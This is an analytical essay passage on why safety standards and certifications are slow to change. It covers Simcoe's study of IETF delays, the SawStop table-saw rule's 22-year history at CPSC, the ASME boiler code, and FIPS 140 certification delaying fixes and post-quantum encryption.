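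"Standard" is 1 for a standard and 0 for a non-binding document, and "share" is the commercial percentage. The coefficient *α* accounts for any constant difference between the two kinds of document. *β* (not the discount factor from the model) accounts for anything that makes commercial groups faster or slower at publishing either kind. *τ* is the extra delay that commercial participation adds to standards alone.

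He estimated *τ* at 7.8 days per percentage point. Over the 30-point rise in private-sector participation, that adds up to 234 days, or about eight months.

Part of that figure comes from the control group, the non-binding documents. For each extra point of commercial participation, these appeared 3.3 days sooner, while the standards took about 4.5 days longer. Simcoe's method adds the two together, assuming that the standards would also have become faster without conflict. If that assumption is wrong, the effect is closer to four months than eight.

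His other estimates give a similar range:

| Method | Extra days per percentage point | Over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 7.8 | 234 days |
| Only standards and controls with similar characteristics | 6.8 | 204 days |
| The same, comparing documents within each working group | 5.4 | 162 days |
| Correcting for documents that changed category | 12.3 | 369 days |
| Standards alone, without a control group | 4.2 | 126 days |

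The correction in the fourth row addresses the main weakness of the control group. Authors can give up on a contested standard and publish it as a non-binding document, so the control group can include long disputes. One protocol went through 48 revisions as a proposed standard before it was published as a non-binding document. Simcoe used the wording of each first draft to predict which category its authors had intended. Drafts that stated requirements in capital letters, such as "MUST", were more likely to be meant as standards. The estimate rose, as one would expect if the control group had included disputed standards, but it also became much less precise.

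Simcoe's main estimate covers 1,166 published documents and leaves out expired drafts, which IETF participants told him were often failed standards. The estimate may therefore miss some of the worst disputes. When he added the expired drafts in a separate model, commercial participation still slowed standards relative to the controls.

The commercial share is also only an indirect measure of conflict. Firms may bring more complicated problems to a working group, and if those problems complicate its standards more than its other documents, delay caused by complexity will be attributed to bargaining. Simcoe's more direct measure, the number of related patents that the authors' employers held, had no clear effect on the gap between the two kinds of document.

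Two other findings fit the bargaining explanation better than complexity. Each point of commercial participation added 7.5 days to standards for applications and 11.7 days to those for the transport layer just beneath them, where firms were launching new products, but only 1.6 days to those for the well-established basic internet layer. Standards with academic or non-profit authors also took about five months longer. Simcoe suggests that such authors have less to trade, since they cannot offer patent licences or support on another committee. Slow writing does not explain the delay, because their non-binding documents took no longer than anyone else's. However, the academic effect shrinks to three months and loses statistical significance in comparisons within working groups.

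Commercialisation cannot explain all of the IETF's later slowdown. McQuistin and colleagues (2021) found that the average time from first draft to publication, across all document types, rose from 469 days in 2001 to 1,170 in 2020. Firms already supplied more than 80 per cent of participants by 2001. Even if that share had then risen to 100 per cent, the rise would have added at most 156 days by Simcoe's main estimate, less than a quarter of the increase.

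### From compatibility to safety

Simcoe suggests that the same reasoning applies to certification schemes and codes of conduct, though he tested it only on internet standards. Some safety standards also create winners and losers, for instance when a committee must choose between two firms' protective devices. But safety committees differ from the committees he studied, and most of the differences are likely to lengthen delays.

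The theories assume that the firms want a standard. In Farrell and Simcoe's model, both firms would rather accept the rival's proposal than have no standard, and neither earns anything until they agree. A firm that already sells a product without a safety standard can keep selling it during the talks, so delay costs it little and may save it the expense of a redesign. If every proposal would leave the firm worse off than having no standard, it has no reason ever to give in, and only a vote or an outside authority can end the dispute.

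Delay also harms people who are not on the committee. The delay Simcoe calls efficient is efficient for the members, and he makes no claim about its effect on users. In the example without conflict, two firms meet five times on average. Suppose that each further meeting also leaves the public exposed to a hazard, at a cost of 12. Counting that cost, the committee should accept any proposal above 60, which would take two and a half meetings on average to find. The firms would still wait for a proposal above 80, because they do not bear the extra cost.

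The public may also gain from a better standard, which is a reason to wait longer. If each unit of quality were worth 6 to the public and 1 to each firm, the best threshold in the example would return to 80. A safety committee can therefore be too slow or too hasty, depending on whether the public loses more from waiting or from a weak rule. The lifeboat committee of 1911, for example, reported quickly but proposed a weak rule.

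That case also shows a danger in concessions. In Simcoe's model, easier concessions always speed up agreement and leave the members better off. On a safety committee, the easiest concession may be a looser limit or an exemption for one member's product. The members may then agree quickly only because workers or passengers bear the added risk.

People outside the committee could join it, but taking part is expensive, and everyone benefits from a good standard whether or not they attend. Even many firms stay away. Simcoe's 2013 paper cites a count showing that only 71 of the 245 companies making equipment for one version of Ethernet, the common system for wired networks, had attended the committee's meetings. The firms with the most at stake in a particular technology are the most likely to attend. Passengers and workers each have far less to gain from attending than an equipment maker does,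 so a committee open to everyone may still hear little from them.

Agreement on a safety standard also changes firms' behavior less than agreement on a compatibility standard does. A firm that ignores a popular compatibility standard loses customers because its products will not work with others. Buyers often cannot see whether a product meets a safety standard, so firms have a weaker reason to comply until an inspector, insurer or large customer checks.

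## Who gains from a slow standard and who pushes for a fast one

A stricter safety standard usually costs one group money and spares another group injuries, and committees and regulators hear far more from the group that pays. This does not always decide the outcome. American steam boiler makers came to want a common safety code in the 1910s, while table saw makers resisted a safety device for more than twenty years.

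### What each party stands to gain or lose

| Party | Gains from a stricter standard | Losses from it |
|---|---|---|
| Established makers | Cheap rivals can no longer undercut them on safety | Redesign, new tooling, lost sales, lawsuits over older models |
| New entrants | A market for a safer design | Testing and design costs that weigh more on a small firm |
| Patent holders | Royalties, or customers with nowhere else to go | Pressure to license their patents cheaply |
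| Test laboratories | More products to test | Friction with the makers who pay their fees |
| Insurers | Fewer claims | Lower premiums once the risk has fallen |
| Regulators | Fewer accidents to answer for | Years of staff time and the risk of losing in court |
| Workers | Fewer injuries | Retraining, and sometimes jobs |
| Consumers | Fewer injuries | Higher prices and fewer models to choose from |

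Those who pay for a revision are generally few and already organised, and they know roughly what it will cost them. The people it protects are numerous, and most of them do not expect to be hurt. *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), a proposal by the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), provides an example. Twenty-three firms supplied table saws to the American market. The proposed safety device would have cost between $208 million and $401 million a year, or about $9 million to $17 million per firm if the firms had absorbed it all. (CPSC expected them to pass it on to buyers, but also to lose sales.) The harm was larger in total, but it was spread over about 8.2 million saws. Each year about one saw in 167 caused an injury needing medical treatment, and the annual cost of these injuries averaged about $480 for every saw in use. A firm therefore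 had far more reason than a saw owner to send a lawyer and an engineer to years of meetings.

Some of the people a rule would protect also argue against it. CPSC received 437 comments on an earlier version of the proposal, and only about 66 supported a mandatory standard. Many hobbyists and small workshop owners, including some who already owned the safer saw, wrote that they would rather weigh the risk themselves.

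### The saw that stops on contact with skin

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. In 1999 Stephen Gass, a patent lawyer and amateur woodworker with a doctorate in physics, wondered whether a saw could stop its blade fast enough to save a finger, as a CPSC commissioner recounts in *Statement of Commissioner Robert S. Adler*. Gass's saw puts a small electrical signal on the blade. Skin conducts electricity much better than dry wood, so a finger's touch changes the signal and triggers a brake. The brake stops the blade within milliseconds, and the blade's momentum carries it below the table. The user should get only a nick, but the brake cartridge and usually the blade then need replacing.

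Gass's company, SawStop, first tried to license the invention. It showed a prototype at a trade show in August 2000 and asked makers for about 8 per cent of the wholesale price. Ryobi agreed in January 2002 to a royalty starting at 3 per cent, but by that June Ryobi and the other leading makers had all decided against licensing it.

Saw makers had ordinary reasons to hesitate over SawStop's device. Nobody had tried it in the marketplace, and SawStop itself thought it might take until 2008 to fit it to every saw. The device also did nothing to stop kickback, in which the blade throws the wood back at the user. But the makers also worried that if one of them adopted the device, anyone injured on another maker's saw could tell a jury that a safer design existed. SawStop's vice president recalled a February 2001 talk by a Black & Decker representative, and took it to mean that if no maker adopted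 the device, the industry could argue in court that it was not viable. The fear of lawsuits was realistic, as a Boston jury in 2010 awarded $1.5 million to a man who had injured his hand on a Ryobi saw that lacked such a device.

In December 2002 Gass proposed that Underwriters Laboratories (UL), the testing organisation that publishes the voluntary American standard for table saws, require the device on every saw. UL's table saw panel rejected the idea. On 15 April 2003 he and his colleagues petitioned CPSC to require the device by law. SawStop began selling its own saws in 2004.

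The UL panel did revise its standard, requiring a new blade guard from January 2010. The guard was made of separate pieces that users can remove and refit, mounted on a curved plate that keeps the cut from closing on the blade. Any maker could build it without a licence from SawStop. In 2015 and 2016 UL again proposed the stopping device, as a test in which a probe standing in for a finger moves into the blade at one metre per second and must be cut no deeper than 4 millimetres. CPSC's staff supported both proposals, but both failed. UL evidently wanted more than its own panel would vote for, because in 2017 it published the test as a recommended practice and told CPSC that it expected the technology to reduce injuries further.

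SawStop sued the makers in 2014, alleging that they had agreed to boycott its device and had rigged the UL panel. In *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker Inc* (2015), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the boycott claim proceed but rejected the claim about the panel. The court held that firms may lawfully vote against a rival's proposal for their own commercial reasons, as long as they follow the body's ordinary procedures. It contrasted an earlier case in which a firm had packed a panel with paid supporters to ban a competing product. UL had banned nothing, and SawStop could still sell its saws with UL's mark. Antitrust law therefore gives an inventor some protection against a committee that shuts a product out, but hardly any against one that declines to require a safety feature.

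The boycott claim ended without a trial. The Fourth Circuit's *SD3 II LLC v. Black & Decker (U.S.) Incorporated* (2018) found that SawStop had known enough to sue by 2003 and had missed the four-year deadline. The ruling describes a vote at the 2001 meeting of the Power Tool Institute, the makers' trade association, to pool test data and develop a rival finger-sensing device, but leaves open whether the makers also agreed to refuse licences.

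### The Commission's estimates and the makers' case

CPSC took eight and a half years to move from the petition to its first formal step.

| Date | Step | Vote | Estimated injuries a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2011 | Notice that it was considering a rule | Unanimous | 67,300 |
| May 2017 | Proposed rule | 3–2 | 54,800 |
| September 2019 | Instruction to staff to prepare a final rule | 4–1 | – |
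| October 2023 | Revised proposal | 3–1 | 49,176 |
| September 2025 | Withdrawal | – | – |

CPSC valued the injuries that needed medical treatment at $2.36 billion a year when it announced the 2011 notice, and at $3.97 billion in the 2023 proposal. Amputations made up about 9 per cent of the injuries and 55 per cent of the cost.

By law, CPSC could not impose its own rule if makers were following a voluntary standard that dealt adequately with the danger. The case for a rule therefore depended heavily on whether the new guard worked, and CPSC's evidence was mixed. In its study of injuries in 2017, CPSC estimated that the risk was about seven times as high on saws with older guards as on saws with the new one. The Power Tool Institute took this as confirmation that the voluntary standard was working. But emergency departments treated an estimated 30,100 blade injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in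 2021, when most saws in use had the new guard.

The two findings are hard to reconcile. If the guard cut the risk to a seventh, replacing half of the old saws should have reduced injuries by about 43 per cent, a fall too large to be lost in the survey's margin of error. CPSC suggested that more careful people may have bought the newer saws. Users also took the new guards off, as they had the old ones. Of the 299 accidents the Institute analysed, 35 per cent involved saws with the new guard, and over half of those users had removed it. The flat trend seems the better evidence.

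The proposed rule would have limited the cut to 3.5 millimetres in a similar test, let makers choose how to meet that limit, and given them three years to comply. CPSC estimated that complying would add $193 to $651 to the cost of a small bench saw, basing the low figure on SawStop's estimate and the high one on the Institute's. For larger saws, the range was $321 to $1,002.

CPSC estimated the net benefit at $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. This is somewhat too high because CPSC assumed the device would prevent 90 per cent of injury costs but counted all of them as prevented in its final calculation. Using 90 per cent lowers the range to about $1.11 billion to $2.07 billion.

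The result also depends on how one values suffering. Pain and suffering, which CPSC priced from jury awards, made up 69 per cent of the injury costs. Without them, and assuming the same share for every type of saw, the device saves about $980 over the life of a bench saw. That is more than the low estimate of its total cost ($338) but less than the high one ($1,210). Adler argued from the 2017 figures that the rule would pay for itself even without counting pain. On the later figures, that holds for cheap saws only if the true cost is towards the lower end of that range.

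Saw makers warned in the Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule* that saws would more than double in price, that some manufacturers would leave the market and that small ones might close. CPSC conceded much of this. It expected the price of the cheapest saws to rise from under $140 to $400 or more, and total sales to fall by between 17 and 50 per cent. Seven of the 23 suppliers were small firms, and CPSC could not promise them a licence on terms they could afford. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Advocacy Comments on CPSC's Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024), from the federal office that speaks for small businesses, called the analysis of these effects deficient. Buyers put off by the price might also keep an old saw or cut wood in a more dangerous way.

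### One firm's patents

Bosch had shown that another maker could build such a saw. Its REAXX used a small explosive charge to drive the blade below the table without damaging it. In CPSC's tests, it limited cuts about as well as SawStop's saw. SawStop filed a patent complaint in July 2015, and in January 2017 the US International Trade Commission barred Bosch from importing the REAXX. Four months later, CPSC proposed to require this kind of protection.

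The royalty SawStop asked for in 2000, 8 per cent or $24 on a saw with a wholesale price of $300, was modest beside the cost of the redesign. But once the law requires rivals' products to include a patented feature, the patent holder can demand far more or refuse them a licence. Standards bodies often deal with this by asking patent holders to promise licences on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. ToolGuyd's *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech* reports the companies' complaint that SawStop pressed for a mandate without making such a promise. It also quotes Gass as saying that the firm had "tried to patent everything that we could".

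In February 2024, SawStop offered to open one patent to the public on the day a proposed safety rule took effect, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *SawStop to Dedicate Patent to Public Amid Proposed Safety Rule* (2024). In May it sued Felder, an Austrian company that CPSC had named as a possible competitor and whose saw senses a hand before it touches the blade. Two commissioners, Feldman and Dziak (2024), replied in *Table Saw Lawsuit Underscores SawStop’s Intention to Act as a “Gatekeeper”* that SawStop owned more than 100 patents and was offering only one.

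Peter Feldman voted in 2019 to have staff prepare a final rule on table saws, but as acting chairman in August 2025 he announced that CPSC would drop it, along with other proposals that the agency called costly, unsupported and anti-competitive. According to Woodworking Network's *Consumer group blasts FTC for ‘undermining table saw safety standards’*, the Federal Trade Commission had recommended rolling the rule back, and the National Consumers League objected. The formal notice in the Federal Register (2025) is dated 29 September, more than 22 years after the petition. To regulate the saws in future, CPSC must begin with a new proposal.

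The patent objection was a good one, and it also supported a different rule. CPSC had no power to license patents or control prices, but it could have waited for more of the patents to expire, or Congress could have made licensing a condition of the mandate. Two of SawStop's patents had already expired by 2023. The makers' joint research might have offered another solution. In CPSC's *Historic Table Saw Rule Could Provide Greatest Net Benefits*, a commissioner who wanted a faster rule noted that the joint venture appeared to have produced workable safety features, and asked the firms which of them could use the technology.

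### Boiler insurers and the first boiler code

The water in a steam boiler is far hotter than its normal boiling point, and only pressure keeps it liquid. If the shell tears, the pressure drops and much of the water turns to steam at once, with enough force to throw a boiler weighing several tons through a roof. North America had at least 10,000 recorded boiler explosions between 1870 and 1910. Congress had passed a weak inspection law for steamboats in 1838 and a stronger one in 1852, but neither covered factories.

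Insurers began inspecting factory boilers before most legislatures regulated them. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, was modeled on an association of steam users in Manchester, England. Its inspectors examined a boiler before the company would cover it, and came back regularly. The company spent a large part of its premiums on inspection because preventing an explosion cost less than paying for one. It also published lists of explosions with their causes, so it had both the evidence and a financial reason to act on it. But it had no power over owners who bought no policy, and it could not stop makers from selling them poor boilers.

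On 20 March 1905 an old boiler, in use in place of a newer one, exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. It shot up through the building, which collapsed and burned, and 58 people died. The boiler had a lap seam, in which the edges of the shell plate overlap and are riveted together. Such a shell is not quite round, so it flexes slightly at the seam whenever the pressure changes. Over the years a crack can form beneath the overlap, where an inspector cannot see it. Inspection alone could not deal with this hazard, and the remedy was a rule about how to build the seam.

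Massachusetts set up a Board of Boiler Rules in 1907, and the first rules, about three pages long, were approved that August. Ohio followed with its own in 1911. Other states and cities had different requirements or none, so a boiler built legally for one buyer might be illegal for another a few miles away.

In 1911, Edward Meier, who ran a boiler company and was president of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), appointed a committee of seven to write a boiler code. Its members came from boiler making, materials supply, insurance, consulting and the universities. They started from the Massachusetts and Ohio rules and sent about 2,000 copies of a draft to makers, insurers, inspectors and professors. After public hearings and many revisions, ASME adopted the 114-page code early in 1915, though it bears the date 1914. The code had no legal force until a state or city adopted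 it.

Insurers, engineers and makers each had something to gain from a single code. Insurers could expect fewer claims, and known designs are easier to inspect and price. Engineers gained authority over a subject that legislators would otherwise have settled without them. Makers had resisted state regulation, but once several states had rules, a single code let them use one set of drawings, build boilers for stock and sell them in any state that accepted the code. It also protected careful makers from competitors who saved money by using thinner plate or weaker seams.

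### What sped one rule and slowed the other

Massachusetts and Ohio had already imposed rules on boilers, so if boiler makers rejected a common code, they would have to comply with a growing number of different ones. No state required the stopping device on table saws, so saw makers could keep selling their existing saws while the argument continued. The bargaining models suggest that a firm in this position has the least reason to give in.

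The losses from boilers and saws also fell on different people. A boiler explosion wrecked the owner's factory, which the owner insured, so one insurer collected the premiums, paid the claims and employed the inspectors. Most of the estimated cost of a saw injury was the victim's own pain, which the maker's or owner's insurer would not ordinarily cover unless the victim sued and won. Health insurers, employers and families each bore a small share of the rest. Insurers press for a safety rule when they would otherwise pay for the harm, and the same condition applies to insurers of AI systems.

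Liability discouraged saw makers from adopting the device, because doing so would have helped people injured on older saws argue that the industry could have protected them. Boiler makers faced no close parallel, and those who built to the ASME code could cite it as evidence of good practice.

It also mattered who owned the remedy. Boiler makers could build a stronger seam without a competitor's permission. With table saws, SawStop owned the patents and was the only party with a large, concentrated interest in a strict rule. Without the company, there might have been no petition and probably no device to require. But its stake in the outcome gave opponents their most persuasive argument, and people at risk of losing fingers had no advocate as motivated as SawStop.

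The legal routes also differed. Massachusetts gave a board the power to write boiler rules, while CPSC had to justify each proposal against the voluntary standard and show that each proposal was the least burdensome adequate remedy. CPSC's majority also changed several times during the 22 years.

### Do disasters drive revision?

Massachusetts had no board until more than a year and a half after the Brockton explosion, and by then another shoe factory boiler had exploded, in Lynn in December 1906. The ASME code came a decade after Brockton, and its immediate cause was the conflict between state rules. Writers on safety codes often cite Brockton as an example of disasters producing them, but this history supports a weaker claim.

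Other explosions led to much less action. In 1854 a boiler at the Fales & Gray railway car works in Hartford blew up and killed about 20 people. Connecticut passed a boiler inspection law ten years later. In April 1865 the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them Union soldiers returning from Confederate prison camps. The country was preoccupied with the end of the Civil War and Lincoln's assassination, and Congress did not overhaul the steamboat laws until 1871.

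Selection also makes it hard to tell whether explosions caused boiler laws. There were 10,000 explosions in 40 years, or about 250 a year, so any boiler law would have closely followed one, whatever led legislators to pass it. Historians of a code naturally begin with the accident that preceded it and leave out accidents that changed nothing.

Standards also change without a disaster. UL's panel adopted the new saw guard even though no single accident had drawn attention to the subject. A petition for a much stricter rule was before CPSC at the time, which may have helped, since a better voluntary standard gives a regulator less reason to step in.

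A disaster can make a known harm visible all at once. Emergency departments treated an estimated 2,800 table-saw amputations in 2017, but these happened one at a time in garages and workshops, and none forced a legislature to meet. Many of the Brockton victims, by contrast, died together in one building, in front of their town. Even then, the result depends on whether somebody has a workable remedy ready and the authority to impose it. The *Titanic* fits this pattern, since the Board of Trade already had its surveyors' stricter lifeboat scales on file, and the sinking mainly changed what the Board was prepared to demand.

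## How certification holds back changes to a certified product

A software certificate covers one exact version in one exact configuration, so the next version starts without one, even if the only difference is a security fix. Customers who must use certified products then wait for a new evaluation or stay on the old version. Suppliers may change their software every month. A liner, by contrast, would hardly change before its certificate expired a year later, so a Board of Trade surveyor had "finished with" it once he signed his declaration.

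### The supplier's choice

A supplier that improves a certified product has to pay for another evaluation, and it may lose sales while it waits for the result. Releasing the improvement pays if

*V* > *C* + *s* × *w*

Here *V* is what the improvement is worth to the supplier, *C* is the cost of the new evaluation, *s* is the value of sales lost per month of waiting, and *w* is the wait in months.

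Suppose, using invented figures, that an improvement is worth $500,000, the evaluation costs $150,000 and the supplier loses $30,000 of sales for each month it waits. With a three-month wait, the total cost is $240,000 and the supplier goes ahead, but a 13-month wait raises the cost to $540,000 and the supplier drops the improvement.

Suppliers can limit the lost sales by continuing to sell the old certified version. They can also save up improvements and certify them together. Suppose each month's development work would earn the supplier an extra *g* a month once it was on sale. If the supplier certifies a new version every *T* months, the evaluations cost *C*/*T* a month and the unsold work costs *gT*/2 a month on average. The total is lowest when

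*T* = √(2*C*/*g*)

With *C* at $150,000 and *g* at $3,000, the best interval is ten months. If the evaluation cost four times as much, the best interval would double to 20 months. The wait for the certificate adds to the delay, so with a 13-month wait and a ten-month interval, the certified version is between 13 and 23 months behind the supplier's latest work.

The supplier considers only its own gain, so it may leave a flaw unfixed if the harm falls on customers who cannot see it. Peter Hesse made this complaint in a comment on *Why FIPS 140 Means Running Old Code*, a post on security specialist Ryan Hurst's blog, Unmitigated Risk. He wrote that suppliers who change the code must pay again and wait a year or more, so "leaving the bug alone is the cheap move".

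### From the laboratory to the certificate

FIPS 140 is the US and Canadian standard for cryptographic modules, the software or hardware that encrypts data and handles the keys. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the certification scheme with the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security. US federal agencies that need encryption must use a certified module. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, the scheme treats data encrypted by any other module as "unprotected plaintext", however good the encryption is.

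The supplier first hires an accredited laboratory, which checks the algorithms against known answers, examines the source of random numbers and tests the module against the standard. The laboratory then sends its report to the government reviewers. NIST's *Modules In Process* defines the stages that follow, and a list from NIST (2026) gives each module's stage on 30 November 2026.

| Stage | What happens | Modules |
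|---|---|---|
| Cost recovery | NIST collects its fee | 3 |
| Pending resubmission | The laboratory corrects problems found in a quick first check | 13 |
| Pending review | The module waits for a reviewer to be free | 13 |
| Review | Reviewers read the report and prepare comments | 69 |
| Comments, with the laboratory | The laboratory answers and may test again | 52 |
| Comments, with the government | Reviewers consider the answers | 19 |
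| Finalisation | Both sides make a last check | 3 |
| Undisclosed | The supplier has chosen not to appear by name | 9 |

Some of the delay comes from laboratories rather than the government. In November 2026, 65 of the 172 named modules were waiting for a laboratory to act, one of them since January. If a laboratory leaves comments unanswered for 180 days without giving a reason, NIST drops the module and the supplier has to start again.

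Testing a simple module typically takes two to four months, and the queue extends the whole process to about a year, according to *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process*, a conference talk by Jason Lawlor (2025) of the testing laboratory Lightship Security. Lawlor estimated that about 15 people ran the programme for the US and Canadian governments. A certificate normally lasts five years.

Changing the standard itself took much longer, with seven and a half years between the new edition's approval and the end of the changeover. NIST approved the current edition, FIPS 140-3, on 22 March 2019 (NIST, *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*). It began accepting modules under that edition in September 2020, and by April 2022 it had stopped taking new ones under the 2001 edition, FIPS 140-2. *FIPS 140-2 Sunset* (Ivezic, 2026) reported that the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates moved to a historical list on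 21 September 2026. Agencies can keep those modules in existing systems but should not put them in new ones. The new edition takes its requirements from a 2012 ISO/IEC standard, so its technical core was already 14 years old when the changeover ended.

Some suppliers reached the September deadline without a new certificate. FedRAMP (2026), the US government's approval programme for cloud services, gave them three options. They could switch to a module that already had a FIPS 140-3 certificate, keep the old module, or install the new one before NIST had certified it. Suppliers who chose either of the last two had to record the decision as an open risk. FedRAMP declined to say which option was best.

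### The rules for changed versions

NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) lists twelve kinds of submission. Six of them cover the most important cases.

| Change | What the laboratory does | Queue |
|---|---|---|
| New brand name on an identical module | Confirms that the modules are identical | Separate, faster |
| Change that does not affect security | Confirms this and tests the affected parts | Separate, faster |
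| New operating system or hardware | Repeats the algorithm and regression tests | Separate, faster |
| Fix for a publicly listed vulnerability | Checks that nothing else has changed and runs a set of standard tests | Separate, faster |
| Other security changes of less than 30 per cent | Tests the affected parts against current guidance | Main queue |
| Anything larger | Tests the whole module | Main queue |

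The 30 per cent limit applies separately to each type of security feature, such as algorithms, services and self-tests. A supplier that changes two of a module's ten security services has changed 20 per cent of them and stays within the limit.

Under the FIPS 140 rules, a supplier can get a repair certified faster than an improvement. A supplier fixing a listed flaw can avoid the main queue, but one adding a stronger kind of encryption usually has to wait there alongside entirely new modules. Suppliers also have to make each change before it can be evaluated, whereas American regulators can approve some planned changes to medical software in advance.

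Thales' *Reconciling vulnerability responses within FIPS 140 security certifications* (2018) describes two years of work on the fast route for fixes before NIST adopted it in May 2018. Thales is a supplier that helped to design the route.

Even on this route, the repaired version has no certificate at first, while the flawed one still does. An agency that strictly follows the certification rule would keep running the flawed version. Once the new version is certified, NIST normally removes the old version's certificate, so customers who have not updated lose their certified status. That gives them a strong reason to update, but only after the supplier has completed certification.

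### Nineteen months for quantum-resistant encryption

A large quantum computer could break the methods most computers now use to agree on encryption keys. An eavesdropper can record messages today and decrypt them when such a machine exists, so every month of delay in replacing these methods leaves more data exposed. NIST has approved replacements, including ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures.

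OpenSSL, a free encryption library that many servers and applications use, added both in version 3.5, released on 8 April 2025 (OpenSSL, 2025). Anyone not bound by the certification rules could use them from that day. Lightship had finished its tests by 9 October, when OpenSSL announced that it had submitted the module to the government (OpenSSL, 2025). The certificate followed in November 2026, according to *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026). The government stage took about 13 of the roughly 19 months between release and certification. By then, OpenSSL had released two later series, 3.6 and 4.0, and nearly a third of version 3.5's five years of support had passed.

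OpenSSL submitted version 3.5.4, but the certificate covers 3.5.9. NIST allows suppliers to update a submission during the process, within limits, and a module that is still waiting for review keeps its place in the queue. OpenSSL's *CVEs and the FIPS provider* includes two known flaws that affected the module itself, which OpenSSL fixed in versions 3.5.6 and 3.5.7. If NIST had not allowed these updates, OpenSSL would have had to accept a certificate for a version with both flaws or start again.

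The same software was available with and without a certificate, so the 19 months are a fairly direct measure of how long certification delayed this improvement for regulated users. However, this is only one module, and the 19 months include OpenSSL's own preparation. Certification has also been slow for a rival product. SafeLogic submitted its quantum-resistant module on 19 May 2026 (Archer, 2026, *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*), and more than six months later the reviewers were still considering the laboratory's answers to their comments.

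Few certified modules offer the new algorithms. In December 2026, Hurst found ML-KEM or ML-DSA in 23 of 854 FIPS 140-3 records, or 2.7 per cent. Of these, 17 were software and six were hardware security modules, the tamper-resistant devices in which banks and certificate issuers keep their most valuable keys. Twenty-two covered ML-KEM, 14 covered ML-DSA and 13 covered both. Six of the eight certificates for software with ML-DSA were issued in November. One was for the Go programming language's module, which NIST lists as active until 12 November 2031, five years after its issue.

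The 2.7 per cent figure somewhat overstates the shortage. Many of the 854 certificates predate the new algorithms, and some modules, such as those in self-encrypting disk drives, may have little need for key exchange. But the number of usable products is probably also smaller than 23. A supplier that built OpenSSL into its own application has to rebuild the application, because updating the copy on the customer's computer does not update the one inside the application. Adding an operating system to the tested list takes a separate submission. Customers facing government deadlines to replace old encryption can therefore be left without a certified version of the product they use.

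### Known flaws in certified products

Suppliers and researchers regularly find flaws in products that keep their certificates. *sec-certs* (2023) describes a tool for identifying the affected products. Every week, the tool collects the public documents on products certified under FIPS 140 or Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. It automatically matches each certificate against the US National Vulnerability Database.

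The matching is unreliable because the two sets of documents describe products differently. *Insights from Automated Large-Scale Analysis of FIPS 140 Certificates* (Janovsky, 2024) describes a security chip that the database lists as vulnerable to TPM-Fail, an attack that works out keys from tiny differences in timing. A certified module contains a chip with the same name but different firmware. The project's warnings therefore need checking. sec-certs' *Oracle Linux 9 OpenSSL FIPS Provider*, for example, warns of flaws that "may be associated" with a certificate that NIST issued on 1 June 2026. Janovsky asked NIST and suppliers to give every module a standard identifier to make such checks much easier. He also noted that some certified products contain others, so a flaw in one component can affect many certificates.

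OpenSSL's previous FIPS 140-3 certificate covers version 3.1.2 and runs from 11 March 2025 to 10 March 2030, according to sec-certs' *OpenSSL FIPS Provider*. By August 2026, OpenSSL's own table listed 57 flaws found in its software since the release of 3.1.2. Only six affected the certified part, and one of those was confined to a later version. Of the five that appear to apply to 3.1.2, three were already public when NIST issued the certificate.

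Customers who stay on the certified version must work around these flaws. Two of the three early ones let an oversized key slow the module down, so OpenSSL recommends rejecting such keys before the module processes them. The third could leak information about a signing key through timing, so OpenSSL advises against making that type of signature where an attacker could be running programs in the same data centre. Cloud customers often share a data centre with strangers, so some cannot follow this advice.

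Certifying less of the product may reduce the problem. The other 51 flaws in the same table were outside the certified module, so OpenSSL could fix them without a new evaluation. Lawlor advises suppliers to keep the certified part as small as they can. But this also leaves more of the product unexamined. Unmitigated Risk's *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins* describes flaws that researchers found in U-Boot, a program that starts up many devices and checks that their firmware is genuine. The encryption worked correctly, but there were flaws in the code that read the firmware file before checking it, and that code can be outside the certified part.

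In an earlier count, Unmitigated Risk found no recorded update for 324 of 415 certified modules, or 78 per cent. This is consistent with certification discouraging changes but doesn't prove it, because some of the certificates were recent and some modules may have needed no fix. Hurst is concerned that the code stays the same while AI tools get better at finding its flaws.

Certification has also missed serious flaws that were present from the start. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) lists several in certified products, including ROCA, a key-generation fault that let attackers work out private keys from public ones. The self-tests that FIPS requires caused a weakness in one certified model of the YubiKey, a login device, and the consumer model was safer.

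### The case for a fixed version

Before the scheme began in 1995, each government office judged encryption products for itself, without common requirements. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2024), every office needed its own expertise, and suppliers had to help each one with its evaluation. Few offices could have done this well. A single certificate lets a buyer with no knowledge of cryptography rule out a product that uses a home-made algorithm or implements a good one incorrectly. 808bits criticises the programme but credits it with driving out a generation of worthless encryption products, and considers "no validation, no purchase" a sensible minimum. It gives no figures, but the claim is plausible, because a supplier would have trouble getting a fraudulent product through an independent laboratory.

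Laboratories also need a fixed version to test. If a supplier changed the code after the tests, the laboratory's report would no longer describe the product in use. A fixed version lets many firms share one evaluation. For example, other suppliers can put their own names on OpenSSL's certified module without repeating the tests, as long as they leave it unchanged.

Customers who install every release immediately get fixes sooner, but new versions can also bring new flaws. In 2022, OpenSSL 3.0.4 introduced a bug that could corrupt a computer's memory, and users of the certified module avoided it because nobody had certified that version. The flaw confined to the 3.6 module is another example.

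Hurst accepts part of this defence. He thinks the scheme's practical benefit is making organisations keep important keys behind a clear boundary, often in separate hardware. He cites the Storm-0558 attackers, who obtained a Microsoft signing key that had leaked from its isolated environment and used it to get into customers' email accounts.

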